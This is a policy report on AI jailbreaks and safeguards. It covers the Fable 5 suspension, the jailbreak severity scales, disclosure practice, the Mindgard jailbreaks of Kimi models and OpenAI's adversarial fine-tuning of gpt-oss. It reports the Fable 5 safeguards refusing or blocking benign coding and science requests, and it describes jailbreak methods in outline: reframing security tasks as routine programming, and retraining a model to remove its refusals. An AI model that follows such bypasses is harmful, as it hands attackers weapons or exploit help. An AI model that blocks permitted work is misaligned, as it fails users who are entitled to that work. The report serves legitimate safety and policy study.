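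GAO gave a reason for legislation in an earlier brief on malicious use, where it found that developers' incentives mainly favour better performance over security. A company that adds strict safeguards annoys its customers, while most of the benefit goes to people who never use its product. Legal requirements could place a similar burden on every competitor.

Republican senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis proposed a more limited step in June. Their *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026) would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorists' use of generative AI threatens the United States. These assessments could help establish how often people attempt such attacks with AI and how much it helps them. The bill went to the committee that Hassan will lead, but if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors would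 have to introduce it again.

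## The Fable 5 suspension and the attempt to grade jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models, was off the market for nearly three weeks because a government judged a reported jailbreak serious enough to require its withdrawal. The jailbreak concerned software vulnerabilities rather than pathogens or poisons, but the case is relevant to weapons information because the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not say how serious a jailbreak must be before the developer withdraws a model. Anthropic responded by drafting a public scale for rating jailbreaks.

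### Launch, suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before the launch.

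Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to CNAS, it did so after Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". The department had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the order also affected the company's own staff, many of whom are foreign-born.

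On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Export controls were a poor fit for the problem. They restrict people by nationality, but the jailbreak would have worked for anyone. The order stopped all public use only because Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8 could produce the same results the Amazon report described.

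### How serious was the finding?

The administration said little in public beyond describing a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, though it was not certain at that point.

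Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other available models.

At Anthropic's request, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also reviewed the report. In a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), she explains that the Amazon researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary programming. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into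 scripts for testing repairs. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

Techzine reports that she does not consider it a jailbreak, while Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order.

Moussouris's review is useful but limited. She says she was the only outside expert to read the report, which Anthropic gave her. CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, and her review did not cover any evidence the government may have had from them. But Anthropic spent the following two weeks examining the evidence with the government and Amazon, and did not change its view.

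Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought the original safeguards were strong.

But Anthropic played down one part of the failure, writing that the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". In a fuller post in July, Anthropic listed exploit development among the activities its classifiers should block in Fable 5. The Amazon researchers had obtained a working exploit, so the classifiers had let through something Anthropic meant to stop, even if weaker models could have written it too. Anthropic also said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That is hard to reconcile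 with the one the UK AI Security Institute developed within hours, unless Anthropic was counting only attacks on the released version.

### The fix and the requests it blocks

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, as it does for others that are blocked. Because Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit, a user might still get much the same help. The fallback makes sense if that help was harmless, as Anthropic maintains, but then the classifier protects people from very little.

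The 99% figure also applies to one known technique, so it does not show how the classifier would do against someone who keeps changing the request. FAR.AI's mid-July tests are better evidence of its general strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5's safeguards held, though the tests used only prepared attacks.

The cost falls on ordinary programmers. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

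- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power systems, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic can confirm who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large share as a safety margin.
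- Benign uses, such as debugging and repairing known flaws, which the classifiers should allow.

The new classifier therefore interferes most with work that Anthropic considers benign. Willison agreed with Moussouris and called the episode absurd, arguing that programming models exist to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important ones.

Fable 5's safeguards can make it less useful in a sensitive field. When independent testers counted its refusals as wrong answers, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Its rank fell from second to 94th. Because the questions are about science, the biology and chemistry safeguards probably caused most of the refusals.

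Counting every refusal as a failure overstates the loss for users who get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gap between the first two figures.

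### Did Anthropic's own policy call for withdrawal?

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because the government's order left it no practical alternative. *Redeploying Fable 5* does not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, and nothing in that policy seems to have required a suspension.

The weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, do not cover cyberattacks, and a jailbreak alone does not trigger either commitment to delay a model. The older ASL-3 standard also would not have applied, because the Amazon finding was neither universal nor related to CBRN weapons.

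The promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026, not to deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, might not have applied either. If weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the jailbreak barely changed the risk. The promise would have required Anthropic to show that the remaining risk was still acceptable or stop offering the model if the researchers had obtained abilities unique to Mythos-class models. Under the current policy, Anthropic could decide whether to do either.

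Other developers leave a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member's framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for that risk are difficult to set. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which graded the companies in July, described the frameworks as having "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. In June, neither Anthropic nor the government could point to a published rule on how bad a jailbreak had to be to warrant action.

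### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined such a rule on 30 June and published a fuller draft in July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

To rate a jailbreak, an assessor scores it on four measures.

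| Measure | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output as good as a domain expert's, or help that greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same, or the user must pick the few correct answers out of many wrong ones |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who has the technique can quickly turn it into an attack | Using it takes skilled prompting and many attempts |
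| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

Capability gain is about skill in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using AI models. A jailbreak could give expert-level help but be so awkward that only an experienced jailbreaker could get it to work.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, and the highest totals count as critical. Addition is reasonable if each extra point makes the danger several times greater. For example, if every point on any measure tripled the danger, a jailbreak with two more points than another would be nine times as dangerous, whichever measures the points came from.

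But two jailbreaks with the same total can pose very different risks. One that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three measures gets the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might enable one devastating attack by a skilled team, and the second a larger number of minor attacks.

For this reason, assessors can raise the level above what the total indicates if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced a single output that is severe in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so fundamental that a fix will take a long time. Or it may be much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed jailbreak.

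The floor prevents a company from using its discretion to lower an embarrassing result, but the company could still set the four scores themselves too low. Capability gain is the most important of these because if an assessor scores it at zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, logging software that a vast number of programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it at that time, when no other tool could. The capability gain is high, and the assessor then scores the other three measures. Even if the technique worked only on Log4Shell, and so scored zero for breadth, the assessor could raise the final level because the model had found a new critical flaw in widely used software.

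If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, even if anyone could find the technique online and get it to work on the first attempt.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would also be rated CJS-0, because every model the company tried could do the same. Anthropic wrote these rules shortly after the incident, and they make it look trivial, though the company might well have designed the scale this way without the suspension, since asking what an attacker gains is sensible. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* it also described the company as trying to set rules for the whole industry.

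The moving baseline has the same drawback as measuring a model's risk against competitors' models. Each time a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model become less severe on this scale. An assessor could partly address this problem by recording both what the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools and how much harm its output could do.

### Two other versions

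CNAS published its own four measures on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's first outline. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of an industry-wide scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, calls the scale "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | CNAS, June 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
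| What the attacker gets | Capability gain | "Unlocks": how dangerous the content is, and whether it was already available | Capability gain |
| How widely it works | Breadth | Universality, within one field or across several | Capability scope |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | No separate measure | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
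| Whether it works on long tasks | No separate measure | Depth | Automation counts towards ease of deployment |
| Result | Level 0 to 4 | No numerical score | Four scores of 0 to 3, combined into a rating from low to critical |
| Subject | Cyberattack | Any | Cyberattack |

CNAS measures depth separately, on a scale from a single exchange to long tasks that a model carries out by itself. That scale would have distinguished the Amazon finding, in which people did much of the work by hand, from the UK jailbreak, which the institute's experts extended to agent tasks. Anthropic's assessors could account for the difference under ease of weaponization only if they noticed it.

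The Forum groups its measures into severity and likelihood. Like Anthropic, it gives capability gain the most weight and judges that gain against what attackers can already get, including on the black market. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero, because criminals already sell that service. The Forum stresses that developers should still deal with jailbreaks that score zero, through ordinary security practices and platform policies. A score of three means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a version with no safeguards.

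For now, the Forum advises against relying on its scale. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will take comments until 21 December 2026 and test the scale on different jailbreaks.

### Levels without deadlines

A rating is more useful if people know what the developer must do in response. Anthropic commits to a specific action only for its most severe class, promising to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed the severity. It sets no time limit for confirming the severity or finishing the fix. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, when anyone would expect a prompt response. For the lower levels, it says only that the rating will help it decide how to respond.

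Anthropic also promised to create a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks "quickly". It did not say at which level it would take a model offline. Its 2025 plan for biological jailbreaks was more specific, with time estimates for fixes and a deadline for corrective action.

CNAS says more about possible actions, suggesting that the government could have a developer patch the jailbreak, correct the safeguards more broadly, limit access to people whose identity it has verified, or cut off public access. More dangerous jailbreaks would call for a faster and stronger response. But CNAS does not match these steps to particular results on its four measures or set deadlines. Kumari describes the Forum's ratings as a way to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Neither her account nor Tom's Hardware's mentions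 a time limit or a level at which a developer should withdraw a model.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems already used in software security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use it, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is used to decide how urgently to act. The new jailbreak scales cover severity and, to some extent, likelihood, but they have no equivalent of SSVC.

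Such a system could be fairly short. A developer might promise, for example, to block a critical jailbreak within 24 hours of confirming it, or suspend the affected ability until it can. The 24-hour figure is invented, and the right deadline would depend on how quickly engineers can test a new classifier without blocking too many legitimate requests. Even with a generous deadline, the government could have held Anthropic to that in June instead of to an immediate shutdown.

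### Would the scale work for biology?

Anthropic and the Forum designed their scales for cyberattacks, and the most important measure, capability gain, would be much harder to apply to biological weapons. To check the Amazon finding, Anthropic could run the same code through other models and see whether they found the same flaws. Testers can also usually find out within hours whether an exploit works.

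Biologists cannot safely test a weapons protocol that way. They can run trials with harmless stand-ins, but the trial with 153 beginners took a summer and still could not establish whether AI made them more likely to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline "an open question". A company that has just learned of a biological jailbreak would have to rely on expert opinion to estimate the gain, and experts disagree about how much chatbot answers help. If the company wrongly estimated the gain at zero, it would stop the assessment because of the least reliable number in it.

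For biology, it would be safer to drop the rule that a score of zero ends the assessment, at least when nobody has measured the gain. Developers already take this kind of precaution with capability thresholds. Taking it with jailbreaks would cause some false alarms, but temporarily restricting a few biological topics is far less disruptive than taking a whole model offline.

The Log4Shell example also depends on software being repairable. When many tools can find a flaw, defenders can find and fix it too, so a capability everyone has is often less dangerous than one only a few have. Defenders cannot patch the human body in the same way, because vaccines and treatments may take months or years to develop, and for some pathogens they do not exist.

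Suppose only one model can explain how to overcome an obstacle in making a pathogen, and someone jailbreaks it. An assessor would record a large capability gain. A year later, three poorly guarded models give the same explanation to anyone who asks. A new jailbreak of the first model would then have a gain of zero, although far more people could now get dangerous help. That score would be correct for the one jailbreak, but a government that used it to judge the overall danger would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

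Blocking a biological jailbreak also does not take back the answers people have already saved, whereas a software update disables an old exploit on every system that installs it. A scale for biological jailbreaks should therefore account for what people obtained before the fix, so the developer has to search its logs for earlier uses of the technique.

Breadth would be a useful measure for attackers who need help at every stage, but it would understate the danger from a trained biologist who is stuck at only one. An assessor could raise the level based on the severity of the output itself, but only after recognising that it supplied what the biologist lacked.

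Ease of weaponization would also need a new definition. Anthropic uses the term for the skill and effort needed to turn a jailbreak into a working attack, and emphasizes skill in using AI. In biology, most of that effort takes place in a laboratory. A jailbreak that any beginner could use on the first try would get a high score even if almost no beginner could carry out the instructions. Assessors would need one score for getting the answers and another for acting on them.

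Anthropic has continued to treat its biological safeguards separately. In August, it adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests than at launch. The classifier still blocks information with both legitimate and harmful uses, whereas the cyber classifiers allow many lower-risk requests of that kind. The stricter rule for biology makes sense if a mistake there is harder to undo, but Anthropic has not published a scale for rating such mistakes.

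### How outsiders report a jailbreak

Any severity scale depends on developers hearing about jailbreaks, and outsiders find many of them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, who once reported a chemical-weapons jailbreak to xAI, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, argue that the reporting system does not work. They say that many developers have no official channel, that those that do impose strict secrecy, and that companies grade the reports themselves by rules researchers cannot see.

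OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both pay for CBRN jailbreaks through bounty programmes, but researchers must first be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Those who are not admitted, or who refuse to sign, have no safe official way to report what they find. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants may not discuss even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies.

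After the suspension, Anthropic opened a much freer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may alert other developers. But Anthropic does not pay for these reports, so the programme does little to address the company's earlier warning that a researcher without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

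Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber channel because it was under pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports this view. There is good reason for more secrecy about biology, since a published answer remains dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak. But that only justifies withholding prompts and harmful answers, not requiring researchers to keep quiet about a jailbreak's existence or how long the company took to fix it.

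Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. This is awkward because Google DeepMind lists bug bounties and jailbreak patching among its possible safeguards, and Meta promises consistent refusals against known attacks, which requires it to learn about those attacks. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is not the right solution because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. It instead directs users to feedback buttons and a legal form, which give researchers no room to describe a method and no assurance of a reply.

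SpaceXAI asks people to report problems with its models by email. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper emailed it evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company acted on his report or left a known weapons jailbreak in place.

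Legal risk may discourage companies from responding to jailbreak reports. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the danger, which someone could use in a lawsuit. Researchers face legal risk too, because testing for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram already trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning.

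They want developers to narrow their secrecy agreements, publish their grading rules and accept reports year-round. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company and the government at the same time, and give companies limited time to fix it before the researcher can publish. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT's process. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and could gain influence or work from such a system, but the secrecy terms he objects to are in the companies' own rules.

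CNAS would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, rate it, and decide what the public can safely learn. Government agencies can handle classified information about weapons, which a non-profit might not be able to do. But after June, a developer might hesitate to send a jailbreak to a government that could shut down its model. An independent clearinghouse would win developers' trust more easily, but it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal.

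Either arrangement would have helped with the Amazon report. Anthropic would have received the written evidence when the government did, and someone would have tried the technique on other models before the order, when the results could still have affected the decision.

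## Open-weight models and the Kimi findings

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can usually respond because the model runs on its own servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. In 2026 a security company jailbroke two models from Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer that publishes its models' weights (parameters), and obtained biological-weapons advice. A year earlier, OpenAI had tried to settle the question of misuse before publishing its own weights.

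### What Mindgard found

In July 2026 Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Both gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24 article based on the BBC's reporting, quotes Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, as saying that a jailbroken Kimi became "inventive and creative" and would volunteer recommendations on other "nefarious" topics. Mindgard also believed that attackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code and connect to the internet.

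The researchers did not establish whether the weapons advice would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. The finding is therefore good evidence that the models' refusals failed, but not that the advice gave anyone uplift.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. Moonshot contacted Mindgard only after the BBC asked it for comment in September. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after its first email, and the BBC published its report at the end of the month.

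Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was reviewing the matter internally and was talking to Mindgard. It told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. That may be true, but a model that refuses most such requests can still comply every time someone uses a particular jailbreak. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point complains more broadly that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves.

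Moonshot does not appear to have a public safety framework. It is missing from METR's December 2025 list of companies with one, and it was not among the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026. Its slow reply therefore does not seem to have broken any published promise.

The closest thing to a commitment is a statement about hacking that does not cover biology. When Moonshot introduced a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. If that frontier includes closed models, the limit would rise whenever a competitor released a stronger one.

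### Which Kimi models people can download

Moonshot has published the weights of both K2.6 and K3. It launched K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, the day Mindgard first emailed the company. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released them as promised, under a restrictive licence. Even if Moonshot had replied at once, it would have had almost no time to change K3 before people could download it.

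The status of K3 Swarm is less clear. It may be an arrangement built on K3, similar to K2.6's "agent swarm" mode, rather than a separate model. If so, someone with the K3 weights could probably build something like it. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November.

The licence gives Moonshot a legal claim against companies that break its terms, but it would hardly deter someone planning a biological attack. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* notes that developers can download, alter and host K3 themselves.

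### What a developer can no longer do

Most of the responses in other companies' frameworks depend on control that a developer gives up when it publishes weights.

| Response | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the jailbreak | Retrain the model or add a classifier | Publish a new version, which nobody has to install |
| Monitor for misuse | Check conversations | The developer sees no conversations |
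| Ban the user | Close the account | There is no account to close |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off for everyone | Remove the official download, while existing copies keep working |
| Inform the authorities | Report the user and the conversation | Warn that copies exist, without knowing who is misusing them |

Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, called for more effort to identify and prosecute people who misuse AI. Downloaded copies make that harder too, because the developer has no logs to give the police.

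Someone who downloads a model also doesn't get the safeguards that run outside it. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had an active filter, with the published weights on another company's servers, which had no such filter. A user blocked by Moonshot's filter could switch to the other service. However, the audit cannot isolate the filter's effect, because Agarwal also turned off the model's reasoning in the second setup.

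Hosting companies could still provide some protection for very large models. K3's official weights store 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits each, which takes about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many users would have to rent servers or pay a host, which could monitor them and close their accounts. But a developer's framework does not bind other companies, and users can run small models on their own computers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would need only about 10 gigabytes at the same precision, which fits on many laptops.

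Open weights also make jailbreaks less important. Someone with a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and people have already published such versions of many open models. Good refusals may stop a casual user, but a developer can't rely on them against anyone more determined, so it has to decide whether the model is safe to publish without them.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

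Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it assumed that a determined attacker would alter a model before misusing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm by how often the released version refused unsafe requests. They therefore altered the model themselves, as an attacker would.

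OpenAI's researchers imagined someone with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They retrained the larger model to comply with dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while largely preserving its general ability. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking. OpenAI kept the altered models private.

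OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could retrain a released model to reach High, the threshold at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI compared a retrained model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. The retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of four biology tests and below it on the other three. On four external tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was also worse than o3 at hacking, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

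The second question was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. On most tests, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The comparison included Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after retraining. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

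If the model had reached High, OpenAI would have had little choice but to keep the weights private. Retraining removes the model's refusals, and the framework's other accepted protections, monitoring and trusted access, do not work when people download the weights anonymously. Meta's framework also considers how a model will be released. Any developer could add a rule to publish weights only if the model stays below a given threshold after harmful retraining.

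The weakness of such a rule is that the company can apply it only once. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's ability, partly because their training data were limited and their tools simple. If someone finds a better way to draw out a model's abilities two years later, OpenAI can reassess a closed model and restrict access to it, but it cannot take back gpt-oss. A developer therefore needs a wider safety margin for an open release than for a closed one, and probably should not openly release a model that falls just below the threshold.

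### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer could also try to build protection into the weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, the models performed similarly in biology, so the reduction seems to have achieved little.

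Moonshot reports a clearer effect in hacking. It removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training, and the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeds most of the time and outperforms its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified the figures, and an attacker might recover some of the lost ability by retraining the model on the missing data.

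### NBC News's tests of OpenAI's models

In October 2025, two months after the gpt-oss release, NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) described how reporters used a simple jailbreak on several OpenAI models and obtained hundreds of answers with instructions on topics such as explosives, chemical agents, and biological and nuclear weapons.

| Model | Where people could use it | How often the jailbreak worked |
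|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free download | 243 of 250 attempts (97.2%) |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, once a user reached the GPT-5 limit | 49% |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT | None of 20 attempts |

Twenty attempts are too few to show that GPT-5 was immune to the jailbreak. If the jailbreak worked 14% of the time, all 20 attempts would still fail in about one of every 20 such tests. ChatGPT also switched free users to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, so they could reach a much weaker model just by continuing to chat.

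The result for o4-mini shows that a closed model can be almost as easy to jailbreak as an open one. The same jailbreak also failed on the latest version of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. However, OpenAI could update o4-mini and GPT-5-mini for everyone, but it could not change the copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded. NBC News withheld its prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models.

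OpenAI had based its decision to release gpt-oss on a version that refused almost nothing, so the 97.2% figure does not by itself undermine that decision. The answers would also have had to be more useful than the company expected. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many individual steps seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. The sample is small, but it fits OpenAI's conclusion that the model was below High.

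### Do open models below the frontier add risk?

One side of this dispute holds that an open model adds little danger if stronger closed models exist. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. In another test with 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose, while the leading models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

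Supporters also point to the benefits of open models. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations find and repair flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, discusses how far open models are global public goods.

But the institutes tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, whereas K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An expert jailbreaker might prefer a closed model, but K3 could be more useful to someone who can't get past the closed model's classifiers.

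The other side worries about how long the lead will last. Before K3, the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps in the same simulated attack. K3 therefore closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading US models in a single release. It also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it in the institutes' earlier tests.

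*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) discusses a separate UK study from that month on how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. The institute behind it concluded that defenders have "a short window" before today's best cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, agrees that the gap is shrinking. He adds that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well, citing the institute's finding of a larger gap on some tests than on its narrow cyber tasks.

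These estimates concern hacking, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. Either way, the lag limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers. A delay of a few months gives software companies time to fix flaws, but it would help much less against a new pathogen.

A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known biological weapons. An open model that reached the same level a year later would give the same help, even if the best closed models had improved further by then.

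Comparisons with other open models can hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose the danger level on a biology test is 60 points and the best open model scores 45. Four companies each publish a model that scores four points higher than the last. Every company could truthfully say that its release added little, but the fourth model would score 61. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

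## What the law requires when safeguards fail

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California has required large developers to follow theirs since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. None of the three regimes requires a developer to file an incident report about a jailbreak that has hurt nobody. The US government used export controls, rather than any of these laws, to force Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026.

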